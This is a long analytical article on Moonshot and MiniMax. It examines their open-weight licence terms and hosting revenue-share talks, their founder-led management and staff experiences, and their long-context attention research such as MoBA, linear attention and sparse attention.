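A host pays for chips, electricity and staff. The maker pays for these too, as well as for researchers and the training of its next model. Suppose either company spends $5 to produce a million tokens, and the maker charges $15 because it needs the other $10 for research. A host could sell the same tokens for $8 and still make $3. The maker would then have to cut its price or lose customers to a company that contributed nothing to the model.

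This did not happen with K3, at least at first. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering it on OpenRouter on the day of release, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. 华尔街见闻 points out that companies with different chips and costs would not normally all arrive at the same price, but says there is no evidence that Moonshot set it. Hosts may have had to pay Moonshot a share of their revenue, which would leave less room for discounts. Demand also exceeded supply that week, so hosts had little reason to charge less.

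MiniMax had a different complaint about hosts. In remarks that a commenter copied to the download page for its M2.7 model, MiniMax employee Ryan Lee described outside companies that compressed a model too much, set it up wrongly or quietly substituted another one. He said people who tried these versions blamed MiniMax. Several commenters replied that the company could control the use of its name instead of restricting the model.

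Moonshot has also started delaying the release of its weights. It published K2's weights at launch, but K3 was available only through Moonshot for the first eleven days, and K3.1 Pro for about the first twelve. The delay lets Moonshot serve the first customers, when interest is highest.

### What the licences require

Makers can protect themselves better through the licence. These are the main commercial terms for five models:

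| Model | Year | What a commercial user must do |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 2025 | Keep the licence and copyright notices |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Display the model's name if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2026 | Get written permission in all cases and display the name |
| MiniMax M3 | 2026 | Display the name and notify MiniMax once, or get written permission if the product earns over $20 million a year |
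| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Sign an agreement with Moonshot if the company runs a hosting business and its group earns over $20 million a year; K2's display rule also applies |

Hosts paid nothing under K2's licence, which the software licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB classes as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. K3's licence, reproduced in full on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, is much stricter about hosting. Its hosting terms cover any business that gives others access to a model and lets them control what goes into it, for example through an API. They don't cover resellers or finished products that use the model for particular features.

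The $20 million limit applies to the total revenue of the company and its affiliates over any twelve months. Amazon would need an agreement even if K3 brought it only a few thousand dollars. Interconnected calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud company that sells access to models is above it.

The clause also covers more than hosting. A company that meets both conditions needs an agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose", so Microsoft would have to negotiate one to run K3 inside an office program. The licence exempts purely internal use and use through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

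MiniMax's licence terms for M3 cover more companies than K3's do. The licence on MiniMax's download page applies to every kind of product, though it counts only revenue from products that use the model. A software company with no hosting business could earn $100 million a year from an app built on K3 without signing an agreement, and with fewer than 100 million monthly users it would not have to display the K3 name. To do the same with M3, it would need MiniMax's written permission. M3's licence also forbids military use and several kinds of harmful content, which K3's does not mention.

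License terms that treat cloud companies differently predate K3. Baichuan 2's terms allowed free commercial use only to companies that had fewer than a million daily users and did not sell software or cloud services. Baichuan was already worried about cloud companies, though it was too small for the restriction to matter much.

StepFun has not followed suit. It released Step 3.7 Flash under plain Apache 2.0, according to 华尔街见闻, so a cloud company can sell it at any scale without owing StepFun anything. DeepSeek and Tencent license their recent models just as permissively. Zhipu requires an agreement only from hosts whose group earns over $10 billion a year, and it asks them for a security review.

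### The request for 30%

The K3 licence does not set a price. Moonshot was negotiating one with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August 2026, and asked for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The figure comes from Reuters, whose anonymous sources said the talks were at an early stage. Moonshot had already signed similar deals with smaller cloud companies. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, announced one of these deals in July but did not give the percentage.

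华尔街见闻 calculates that if cloud companies sold $1 billion of Kimi services in a year, a 20% share would bring Moonshot $200 million and a 30% share $300 million, without Moonshot having to pay for the computing. That is attractive for a company whose annual recurring revenue had only recently passed $200 million. But the outlet doubts that such a high share can last. A cloud company may accept it while K3 is the best open model, then switch a few months later to a cheaper model with a looser licence.

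The accounting is also difficult. Large customers often buy many services under one discounted contract, so the cloud company and Moonshot have to agree on how much of the contract's revenue comes from K3. Moonshot also needs to check how many tokens the cloud company has sold, but the cloud company has to protect its customers' data.

The agreements also carry a political risk. In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Moonshot denied the accusation. Interconnected argues that an American company that downloads free weights may not legally be doing business with Moonshot, so the government might find it hard to forbid the download. A signed contract with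 regular payments would clearly be business, and sanctions could end it immediately.

China has since made its own rules. From October 16, 2026, companies must register certain AI technology with the commerce ministry before they license it for use abroad (商务部, 2026). The ministry also proposed longer-term limits for models with more than 2 trillion parameters (财新网, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026). K3 and K3.1 Pro are both above that size. So is a 2.7-trillion-parameter model that MiniMax reportedly planned to open (Constantin, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*, July 2026).

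The proposal is fairly lenient toward open release. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that companies publishing a model openly would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied, and that the rules would exempt technology already in the public domain. Selling access through an API or app would not count as an export, but installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would. A company with a very large model may therefore find it easier to publish the weights than to deliver them privately to a foreign customer. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered several current and future models for open release and overseas licensing, according to 每日经济新闻's *MINIMAX：已完成模型开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). It published the weights of M3.1 Flash the same day.

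### Conviction or commercial choice

Yang Zhilin was at first skeptical of open models. In February 2024 he said they would not catch up with closed ones any time soon, because closed projects attracted more talent and money and could test their ideas with more computing power. He said that if he had a leading model, opening it would probably be unreasonable, and that the companies that opened their models were usually laggards or were releasing something small to stir things up.

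By that reasoning, Moonshot was right to open K2, because in July 2025 it was a laggard trying to recover from DeepSeek's success. ChinaTalk noted that Yang had not publicly revised his opinion by then. His engineers made the case for openness instead. They may well have believed it, and Wong's remarks about technical standards sound sincere, but the first reason he listed was recognition.

K3.1 Pro is a better test of Yang's old view because Moonshot was no longer far behind. The model ranked fourth among all models, open or closed, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Franzen reports. Moonshot published the weights anyway, after reducing the model's hacking ability, according to the company's account in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). So Yang has gone further than he expected to in 2024. But when Moonshot needed attention,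 it asked large companies to display a name. It added the charge for hosts only with K3, after it had gained attention and demand had outgrown its own computing supply.

Yan Junjie changed his mind earlier and said so more openly, expressing regret about MiniMax's closed models before R1 showed how well open release could work. Not everyone in his company agreed. When M2.7 came out in spring 2026 with a ban on unapproved commercial use, users complained, and one found that the files had contained a much looser licence six hours before the release. Ryan Lee replied that people inside MiniMax had disagreed about whether to open the model at all, and that the released terms were the best he could get. He warned that a hostile reaction would make it harder for him to argue for the next release.

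MiniMax then relaxed its terms somewhat. When introducing the M3 licence, Lee acknowledged that users had found it excessive to need approval for any commercial use, according to PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*. M3's terms are still stricter than those of M1, which had no revenue limit. MiniMax also sells licences for some of its models through Comfy, a company that makes software for generating images and video. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* page offers a fixed monthly plan but no public price list. MiniMax seems to want the income from large users but cannot risk annoying developers who have several free alternatives.

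Releasing weights suits what Baichuan and StepFun sell. Baichuan has to hand over the weights of any model that a hospital runs on its own equipment, and publishing them lets the hospital's engineers try the model before discussing a contract. A device maker that downloads Step 3.7 Flash for free may still pay StepFun to fit it into a phone or car. StepFun also has less to lose than Moonshot when other companies host its models, because far fewer developers want to buy its tokens.

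## Founder control and daily work at Moonshot and MiniMax

Within five months in 2025, Moonshot stopped most of its advertising and began giving away its main models. MiniMax cut its promotion budget that year and spent more on research. A handful of people made these decisions. By 2026 each company employed a few hundred people and had few managers between the founders and other staff. Moonshot's founders owed much of their influence to how they organised the work, while Yan Junjie also held a majority of the votes at MiniMax.

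### Moonshot's five founders and 300 employees

When Liu visited Moonshot in early 2026, the average age of its staff was under 30. Employees spoke of teams for algorithms, product and engineering, growth, strategy and operations, but the company had no formal departments or job titles. It also had no KPIs or OKRs, the performance targets that large technology companies use to judge their staff. Anyone who needed help asked the right colleague without going through a manager. Yang Zhilin's own status message was "Communicate directly."

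Each of the five co-founders dealt directly with 40 to 50 employees. That covers 200 to 250 people, so at least 50 others must have answered mainly to someone else. Moonshot had some managers, but their teams were very small. When Brandon, who had led almost 1,000 people at earlier companies, asked about a job, co-founder Zhang Yutong told him he would probably manage about two people.

Moonshot also uses titles with outsiders, since press reports call Zhang Yutong its president and Zhang Yutao its chief technology officer. Employees all knew who the five founders were, and the founders made the final decisions at marketing meetings in 2024. Liu's statement that Moonshot has no hierarchy is therefore true mainly of the people below the founders.

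In the year before Liu's visit, Moonshot hired more than 100 people through referrals, which employees jokingly called "human-to-human transmission". If most of them stayed, about a third of the staff got their jobs through friends or friends of friends. The company looked for "taste", which nobody could define. About 80% of employees had attended one of China's elite universities, and at least 50 had founded or worked at a startup.

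There were exceptions. An employee recommended Yannis, whose degree was less impressive, because he had predicted in 2023 that DeepSeek and Kimi would succeed. A mentor listed his 17-year-old intern as first author of a research paper.

Liu thinks Moonshot handled the hardest part of management through recruiting, because people who already trust one another need less supervision. Referrals also helped Moonshot explain why a candidate should choose it over DeepSeek, a question that had embarrassed its recruiters in March 2025. A friend who works there can answer more convincingly than a recruiter. But friends often have similar backgrounds and opinions, so a company that hires this way may have fewer people who notice a shared mistake.

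Employees also changed jobs within the company unusually often. More than half of the thirty people Liu interviewed had changed responsibilities several times, and Liu estimates that 80% were doing completely different work from their previous jobs.

### Why fewer managers give the founders more influence

At Moonshot, the five co-founders can agree on a change of plan and then tell most of the company directly. They have no targets to rewrite, and many employees are used to moving to new work. A conventional company of 300 people, with eight employees to a manager, would need about 38 team leaders and five managers above them. When the chief executive changed the plan, those 43 people would have to explain it to their staff, and some would defend their existing projects and budgets.

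This helps explain how quickly Moonshot changed course in 2025. News that it had suspended much of its advertising came 29 days after DeepSeek released R1, a period that included the Lunar New Year holiday. The head of a large marketing department would probably have defended the budget for longer.

A bad decision can spread just as quickly. Middle managers slow decisions down, but they also hear complaints early and can warn the founders that a plan is failing. Employees told Liu that the co-founders were fairly easy to persuade if the facts were clear. Liu gives no example of an employee persuading them to reverse a major decision, possibly because the founders' discussions were private.

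Their openness to facts probably works best in model design, where engineers can try an idea on a small model before the company commits to it. Moonshot's engineers did this before deciding to keep DeepSeek's attention mechanism in K2. Advertising is harder to test this way. A campaign can attract hundreds of thousands of users in its first week, but the company learns only later how many stayed.

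The founders also have limited time. A co-founder who split half of a 50-hour week evenly among 45 employees would have about 33 minutes for each. Some need much less, but someone whose project is in trouble may need several hours.

Meta has tried a similar arrangement, with about 50 people per manager in one of its AI teams. According to Fortune (2026), the theory is that managers decide faster when they are close to the work, and that employees feel more responsible when they are close to people with authority. André Spicer, a professor of organisational behaviour at Bayes Business School in London, predicted that Meta's arrangement would "end in tragedy". Moonshot was doing very well with a similar ratio in early 2026, but Liu thought its co-founders were beginning to strain under the load.

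Most employees were cautious when Liu asked whether the system would still work with 3,000 people. Liu mentions two earlier experiments. Holacracy replaces managers with self-governing groups, and the Chinese appliance maker Haier divided itself into small units that contract with one another. According to Liu, such systems often run into trouble beyond about 500 people, but the article gives no source for that number.

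The employees have reason to be cautious, because with 3,000 people, each of the five founders would have 600 to deal with. To keep the ratio at 50 people per founder, Moonshot would need 60 people with something like a founder's authority, and they would soon become a layer of management. Yang's wish to keep the company small makes this way of running it possible.

### Employees without targets

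A former employee who had returned to a large technology company gave Liu the clearest account of how this affects staff. Some mornings they arrived at the office not knowing what to do, and nobody necessarily told them whether they were doing well. A large company may be cumbersome, but its employees know when a task is finished and how their managers will judge it. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible at a company where a founder may have half an hour a week for each employee.

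Liu doesn't explain how Moonshot decides whom to pay more and who should receive shares. Because the company has no formal targets, the co-founders' impressions probably matter a lot, which could put people who seldom speak to them at a disadvantage. Liu describes about 80% of the staff as introverts, and some of them may find it hard to ask to discuss their work.

Annie, who had graduated two years earlier, spent a long time trying to build an overseas business for Moonshot without a breakthrough. Colleagues from other teams advised her to give up. She had a better-paid offer elsewhere and said she had cried more over Moonshot than over any other company or any ex-boyfriend. She decided to stay after talking to Zhang Yutong. She later made progress on a difficult project, and her colleague Ty, who was thinking of resigning, changed his mind after seeing her do it.

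The founder's support was good for Annie and probably for Moonshot. But her decision to stay depended on one private conversation, and Liu doesn't mention any regular review where someone might have helped her earlier. The same kind of support could also keep a hopeless project going for another year.

Phoebe, who had moved from advertising to product work, had seen at least three mid-level or senior people arrive from large companies and fail to settle in. One of them left the industry after younger colleagues repeatedly outperformed him. She thinks long experience can be a burden in a field that changes so fast.

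That may be true of someone who has to learn how to train models. But these managers had probably spent years learning to coordinate large groups, and Moonshot gave them hardly anyone to coordinate. Brandon joined anyway, telling the company he would clean the toilets if necessary. Still, the inexperienced staff who planned the 2025 holiday campaign could have used help from someone who had run a national campaign.

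Other employees valued the arrangement. Florence had recently turned down a competitor's offer of double her salary because she liked working without bureaucracy. Win, who had left a large technology company, remembered spending his days there in meetings and doing his actual work at night. Anyone who held Moonshot shares in early 2026 also had a financial reason to stay, because the company's valuation was rising quickly.

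### Working hours during model training

Liu writes that Moonshot does not rely on extreme working hours. Employees can sleep until they wake naturally, do not clock in, and do not have to stay until dawn every night. This still allows for many late nights, such as the night of the Christmas Eve meeting in 2024.

To illustrate the easier version, Liu asks readers to imagine Leo, a product employee, arriving at 10 a.m. and setting three AI agents to work on customer feedback from five markets. By 11:30 he has a finished plan that used to take three people two days. The scenario may not be based on a day Liu observed.

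Dan's account of training models is very different. He joined straight from university, where he had trained models of about 7 billion parameters on 32 chips in a few days. At Moonshot he had to handle far larger models while learning model design, distributed computing and data preparation. He studied so hard that Liu calls it almost "self-abusive". His sleep schedule collapsed, and he spent hundreds of hours watching training metrics.

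Bob, who joined on the company's first day, said he and his teammates checked these measurements first thing every morning during a major run. There were hundreds of thousands of them, and one abnormal curve could mean a fault in the data or the model's design. Liu says everyone who has helped deliver a Moonshot model has felt this "sleepless tension", and attributes it more to curiosity than to anxiety.

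One reason for the night work is that the chips run around the clock, and the company pays for them even when something has gone wrong. If a run uses 2,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a fault that nobody notices for eight hours wastes $32,000.

Some problems also need a quick decision. In one run, Dan's team found that important parameters were behaving dangerously in bf16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so very small changes can disappear in rounding. Halfway through the run, the team switched to fp32, which keeps about seven digits but uses twice as much memory.

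Moonshot does not demand long hours, but the people who train its models still work them. The lack of rules may make this worse for some employees. They have no targets, so there is no agreed point at which they have done enough, and the company may not notice how long they have gone without sleep because it keeps no attendance records.

### Yan Junjie's control of MiniMax

Yan is MiniMax's founder, chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. He can therefore judge whether a plan will work technically, decide whether to pay for it, and lead the board that can question or dismiss him as chief executive. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists financial affairs and major business decisions among his responsibilities.

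His voting power comes from a class of shares with ten votes each. The annual report gives the following figures for Yan and for Yun Yeyi, who was chief operating officer until she became president in March 2026. The other two rows are calculated from its share counts.

| Shareholder | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Yun Yeyi | 3.5% | 7.1% |
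| Alibaba | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| Everyone else | 58.7% | 17.6% |

Alibaba owns half as much of MiniMax as Yan does but has about one-nineteenth as many votes. The other shareholders combined could not outvote him on an ordinary resolution. But Hong Kong's listing rules give every share one vote on a few matters, such as changes to the company's constitution and the appointment of independent directors.

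Shen (2026), in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*, reports that Yan also promised to give loyal employees shares worth 4% of the company and to put another 1% into a fund for open-source developers. After giving these shares away, he would still have about two-thirds of the votes, or somewhat less once MiniMax sold the new shares it was then offering.

MiniMax argues that this share structure lets it benefit from its founders' long-term vision, but warns investors that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders. Both statements are standard for companies with such shares. The warning still matters in practice, because shareholders who lose confidence in Yan can sell their shares but cannot remove him.

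The board provides some check on Yan's control. According to MiniMax's *Relationship with Our Controlling Shareholders*, three of its nine directors are independent, and Yan cannot vote on transactions in which he has a material interest. The independent directors are a former investment banker, an accounting professor and a physicist. Two other directors come from large shareholders, Alibaba and the game company miHoYo.

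The remaining four are executives, including Zhao Pengyu, who heads language-model research, and Zhou Yucong, who heads visual-model research. They know the technology well enough to challenge Yan, but he is their boss. These arrangements should make it difficult for Yan to enrich himself at the other shareholders' expense, though they help less if he makes an honest mistake about which model to build.

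### Staffing at MiniMax

In its prospectus, MiniMax lists a "flat and nimble" organisation among its strengths. The company has no more than three layers of management below the chief executive and forms teams around projects instead of fixed departments. This structure is much less radical than Moonshot's. If Yan and everyone in the first two layers below him each managed eight people, the three layers would hold 584 people. MiniMax had 415 at the end of 2025, so it can keep to three layers and still give everyone a manager with time to talk to them.

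MiniMax's staff are about as young as Moonshot's. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports an average age of 29 in September 2025, with nearly 74% of the 385 employees in research and development. The four executive directors were between 30 and 36 when the annual report came out. Zhao joined in August 2023 from a streaming technology company, where he had worked on recommendation algorithms, and was on the board less than two years later.

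MiniMax evaluates its employees at least once a year and uses the results to set bonuses. These reviews give employees the kind of answer that Moonshot's former employee could not get. MiniMax spent $84.3 million on its staff in 2025, or about $200,000 for each person employed at the end of the year. Share awards made up 29% of this spending, up from 12% in 2024, so employees' pay depended more on a successful listing and was more exposed when the share price fell.

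Both companies expect AI to do work that would otherwise require more people. MiniMax says its "agent interns" support nearly 90% of employees in tasks such as programming, data analysis and recruitment. This support could range from writing most of someone's code to summarising an occasional document. MiniMax began selling a version of the system in January 2026, so the company has a commercial reason to describe it favourably.

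In 2024 MiniMax's head of product, who had led a product team at ByteDance's news app Toutiao, also stepped back from his role. KrASIA's *MiniMax’s product chief steps back amid China’s AI leadership shakeup* quotes a source who considered this "basically the same as leaving". Senior people were leaving several AI startups that year, some to start their own companies, so his case is weak evidence that MiniMax's structure was the problem.

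Most of what is known about working at MiniMax comes from documents the company wrote for investors. These include exact figures for voting rights and staff numbers but do not cover working hours or what happens to employees who disagree with Yan. The argument over the licence for M2.7 shows that employees do disagree about important decisions, and that at least one was willing to say so in public.

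### The arbitration against Yang

Yang faced a challenge from outside Moonshot in November 2024. He and Zhang Yutao had previously run Recurrent AI, which makes AI tools for marketing and customer service. Sun (2024) reports that they and a third executive, Chen Qicong, each held 27.19% of the company.

Five of Recurrent's seven investors, including GSR Ventures and Boyu Capital, began arbitration against Yang and Zhang in Hong Kong. According to unnamed sources cited by TechNode (2024), the investors alleged that the two men had started Moonshot and raised money for it without first obtaining waivers. Startup investors often make founders promise not to start another business, because much of what they are paying for is the founders' time and ideas. A waiver is an investor's agreement not to enforce that promise.

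The founders' lawyer, David Morrison, replied that the case had no legal or factual basis. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* reports that he said his firm would raise objections, while TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Faces Arbitration by Former Investors, Defense Lawyer to File Counterclaim* (2024) reports that he promised a counterclaim, which would have meant demanding something from the investors in return. The two reports may have translated the same Chinese statement differently.

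The dispute also involved Zhang Yutong, who had invested in Recurrent before she helped to build Moonshot, and who reportedly played a large part in bringing in Alibaba. Zhu Xiaohu of GSR argued that fund managers' duty to their investors, like directors' duty to shareholders, is not negotiable. He wanted the case to set an example for founders who leave one startup to create another.

TechNode (2025) reported that by late February 2025 both sides had paid the arbitration centre and the tribunal was in place. Yang had offered to give up some shares, but the investors considered the offer too small. Zhang Yutong faced a possible separate action over her duties to investors. No ruling or settlement has become public since. Arbitration in Hong Kong is normally confidential, so the case may have ended without an announcement.

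Yang's offer suggests he took the claim more seriously than his lawyer's statement implied, although people also settle weak claims to be rid of them. Moonshot does not publish its founders' shares or votes, so it is hard to say whether the case could have led to him losing control of the company. The stakes grew with Moonshot's valuation, which put one per cent of the company at $33 million in August 2024 and about $300 million in July 2026.

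The dispute came at a bad time for a company that depended so heavily on its founders. It involved three of the five people who ran Moonshot, and it continued through the failed holiday campaign and the weeks after DeepSeek released R1. The founders must have spent some of their working time with lawyers. But the case cannot have distracted them completely, because they changed Moonshot's strategy in the same month that the tribunal formed.

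### Whether founder control helped

The founders' power better explains how quickly these companies changed direction than why they made their earlier mistakes. Yang and Yan spent heavily to attract users in 2024, as did much of the industry. A less powerful chief executive would have faced the same investors and might well have made the same choice.

Liang Wenfeng had at least as much control over DeepSeek, but he had no outside investors to satisfy and did not pay to acquire millions of users. This suggests that the need to raise money contributed more to the 2024 spending than founder control did. But Yang also had his own theory about the future value of user data, and nobody else could stop him and his co-founders from acting on it because five people made the company's final decisions.

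There is a stronger case that founder control made the companies faster. Moonshot halted much of its advertising in about a month. Under Yan, MiniMax cut its selling and distribution costs by 40% in 2025 while raising research spending by a third. Wang Xiaochuan reportedly overruled almost all of his co-founders to turn Baichuan to medicine, but it is much less clear that he was right.

Large companies with many managers can also move quickly, as Tencent did when it added R1 to Yuanbao. Moonshot's advantage may have been its ability to drop a line of work, which is often harder in a large company because a department's jobs depend on that work.

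Liu lists Moonshot's reversals, including its moves from advertising to models, from closed to open weights, and from consumers to businesses and back. One employee, Ezra, saw all of these as attempts to keep up with reality. Liu is less sure that every change was justified. When a company changes direction this often, its staff repeatedly have to abandon work they have only just learned to do, and some of the changes only undo earlier ones.

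Both founders have changed their minds, most clearly about open weights, but Moonshot changed its strategy only after DeepSeek had overtaken it. Some members of the algorithm team may have argued in 2024 for putting their kind of work ahead of advertising, but if so, they did not persuade the founders.

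## What happened to long-term research

Some Moonshot engineers began working on a method called MoBA in May 2023, a month after the company's founding. They were still trying to make it work in 2024, while the company was bidding for advertising space, and published it in February 2025. MiniMax worked on the same problem over a similar period and changed its approach twice. These are the best-documented cases of slow research at the four startups, but companies have more reason to discuss research that succeeded than projects they dropped.

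### What MoBA does

Both projects concerned attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights, and adds up the earlier values using those weights. Because the model repeats these comparisons for every token, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work.

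When Moonshot started, most models could process about 4,000 tokens at once. The company wanted Kimi to process 128,000, the length of a book of several hundred pages. That is 32 times as much text and, with standard attention, requires about 1,000 times as much attention computation.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoBA*, describe a way to avoid most of it. They divide the text into blocks and let each token read only a few of them. To choose the blocks, the model averages the keys in each one and multiplies the result by the token's query:

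score of a block = query · average of the block's keys

The token then applies ordinary attention to the highest-scoring blocks. It always attends to its own block up to its own position, and never to later blocks, since the model has to predict that text. The name stands for "mixture of block attention" and comes from mixture-of-experts models, which similarly choose a few experts for each token.

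In a test with a million tokens, Lu and colleagues divided the text into blocks of 4,096 tokens and had each token attend to 12 of them. A token near the end attended to about 49,000 others and skipped more than 95% of the text. Attention ran up to 6.5 times as fast while the model processed the prompt. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in tokens attended to, presumably because scoring and regrouping the blocks also takes time.

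They tested answer quality by converting a small Llama model from Meta to use MoBA, and its scores barely changed. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text, it scored 78.2 out of 100 with MoBA and 78.5 without. But the longest RULER texts had about 128,000 tokens, so attention for each token could still cover more than a third of the text. The model also switched back to full attention when it wrote its answers. The results are good evidence for using MoBA to read long documents, which is what Kimi needed, but weaker evidence for using it everywhere.

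### Three setbacks at Moonshot

Moonshot's staff call the history of MoBA the "three trips to the cliff of reflection". Liu tells it through an engineer called Freddie, who worked on the project from the start. *Inside MoBA*, by a pseudonymous writer called Architect, adds technical details that closely fit Liu's story, so both accounts may come from the same engineers.

Freddie soon had a first design, but Moonshot shelved the idea. Using the design would have meant rewriting the company's training software, and its main model was already halfway through training.

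About six months later, the team produced a simpler version that added no new parameters, so Moonshot could apply it to a model it had already trained. It worked well on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. On a larger model, the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) kept spiking, which usually means something has gone wrong in training. The engineers could not find the cause, and the team spent another six months on the project.

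MoBA was also not ready when Moonshot launched Kimi with a 200,000-character capacity, so the company evidently found another way to offer the feature that made Kimi famous. Liu places this during the second setback, but Kimi came out in October 2023, which by Liu's dates was probably during the first.

Moonshot continued the project even though its product no longer depended on it, when many companies would have stopped. It started what it called a "saturation rescue" and brought in technical experts from other teams. They changed the calculation so that, with the skipping turned off, MoBA should give exactly the same result as full attention. This made errors much easier to find, since any difference had to be a mistake. They also separated MoBA from the software that spreads a long text across several machines. The new version passed the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has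 to find one sentence hidden in a very long text.

The third setback came in fine-tuning, when the engineers trained the model on examples of good answers and it summarised long documents poorly. In a summarisation example, only the summary's tokens, often less than 1% of the total, count towards the loss, and with MoBA each of them attends to only a few blocks. Lu and colleagues suspected that too little of the training signal reached the rest of the document. They solved the problem by using full attention in the last few layers and MoBA in the others.

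Moonshot used MoBA for Kimi's long requests. It published the paper and code on February 18, 2025, the same day TMTPost reported the cuts to Moonshot's advertising. NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, later accepted the paper.

The project had some protection that other slow research might lack. Yang Zhilin believed in its goal, and *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* opens with the line his interviewers remembered best, "Lossless long context is everything." He and two of his co-founders, Wu Yuxin and Zhou Xinyu, co-authored the paper with the engineers. Moonshot may also have found it easier to fund computing than other expenses. If Sina's report about Alibaba's investment is right, the company had $600 million that it could spend only on Alibaba's cloud.

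MoBA shows that a startup under pressure could keep a difficult project going for 21 months, at least when the founders wanted the result and it promised to make the main product cheaper to run. It is weak evidence about research with no obvious use. Liu's only detailed example is of a project that succeeded, and someone whose project never recovered from its setbacks might have described the company differently.

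Moonshot did not get a lasting technical lead from MoBA. Five months after the MoBA paper, it released K2 with the attention mechanism of DeepSeek's V3. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (Xiao, Guo et al., 2025), from a group at MIT and Nvidia, said that the principles behind MoBA's performance were poorly understood and that it had no efficient implementation for graphics chips. The group found that the method depends on how well the model can tell relevant blocks from irrelevant ones. Smaller blocks helped, as did blending each key with its neighbours, and the group wrote software to run small blocks quickly. Because Moonshot had published its code, outsiders did some of the follow-up research for it, but its competitors could also use the results.

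### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax chose a more radical method for MiniMax-01 in January 2025. Most of the model's layers used linear attention, which adds each new token's information to a fixed-size table of numbers and reads from that table instead of going back to every earlier token. The work per token therefore stays the same however long the text becomes. But a whole book has to fit into a table the same size as a paragraph's, so MiniMax kept full attention in some layers.

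M1, MiniMax's reasoning model of June 2025, had the same design. In October, the company released M2 with full attention in all 62 layers, giving up its most distinctive research nine months after presenting it.

So many people asked why M2 used full attention that Haohai Sun, the head of its pretraining, published an explanation, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The main problem was telling whether the mixed design, which used less computation, performed worse. During the work on MiniMax-01, it did as well as full attention on the usual tests of knowledge, mathematics and long texts. MiniMax saw only at a larger scale that the design was clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning. Engineers then made a new test for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or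 what other weaknesses it missed.

Checking would have taken a lot of computing power, which Sun found ironic because a shortage of it was the reason for studying more efficient attention.

MiniMax also ran into serious trouble with numerical precision during M1's reinforcement learning, and Sun says linear attention is much more sensitive to rounding than full attention. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens. But a company also needs to reuse its computation on text a customer has already sent, and to let a small model draft words for the large one to check. Engineers had worked out how to do both with full attention but not yet with linear attention.

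MiniMax also tried a compromise called sliding-window attention, in which some of the attention covers only the most recent text. The table below shows the results from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The first four rows are for the pretrained model, and the last three are for the model after fine-tuning. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
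| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating into English using a grammar book in the prompt | 60 | 45 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service for a phone company | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service for a shop | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The first two rows show no apparent loss in performance from the cheaper version. Performance fell mainly on long texts, which matter most to AI agents because an agent that works for hours builds up a very long record of what it has done. Sun calls this loss unacceptable for agent work.

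MiniMax ran these trials at length, continuing to train several versions on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so training M2 on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² operations. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations, that is some 41,000 chip-hours, or about $80,000. The true cost was probably several times higher because the rule leaves out much of the work on long texts, but it was still small for a company that had spent $140.6 million on computing for training in 2024.

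MiniMax had the resources to test the idea, but a mistake in the final model would have hurt it far more than a failed test. M2 was competing for customers who could easily switch to another model, and Sun writes that quality is "non-negotiable". MiniMax saved computation elsewhere by having M2 use 9.8 billion parameters per token, down from 45.9 billion in MiniMax-01.

MiniMax's engineers had good technical evidence against the designs they rejected. Customers also influenced the decision, since their needs determined which weaknesses mattered. But commercial pressure did not end the research, as Sun wrote that work on attention methods that need less compute was continuing, and the next model confirmed this.

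### What M3 uses

By June 2026 MiniMax had released M3, which can read a million tokens and uses a new method explained in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Like MoBA, the method divides the text into blocks and lets each token read only a few. Its blocks are much smaller than MoBA's, at 128 tokens each. For each token, every group of attention heads picks 16 blocks, so each head reads at most 2,048 tokens, even in a text of a million.

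MoBA chooses blocks by comparing a token with the average of each block, so it may miss one important sentence among many irrelevant ones. M3 instead has a small extra component that scores every earlier token and rates each block by its highest-scoring token. MiniMax trains this component to match the full-size attention. In the first steps of training, the model uses every block so that it does not begin by choosing blocks at random.

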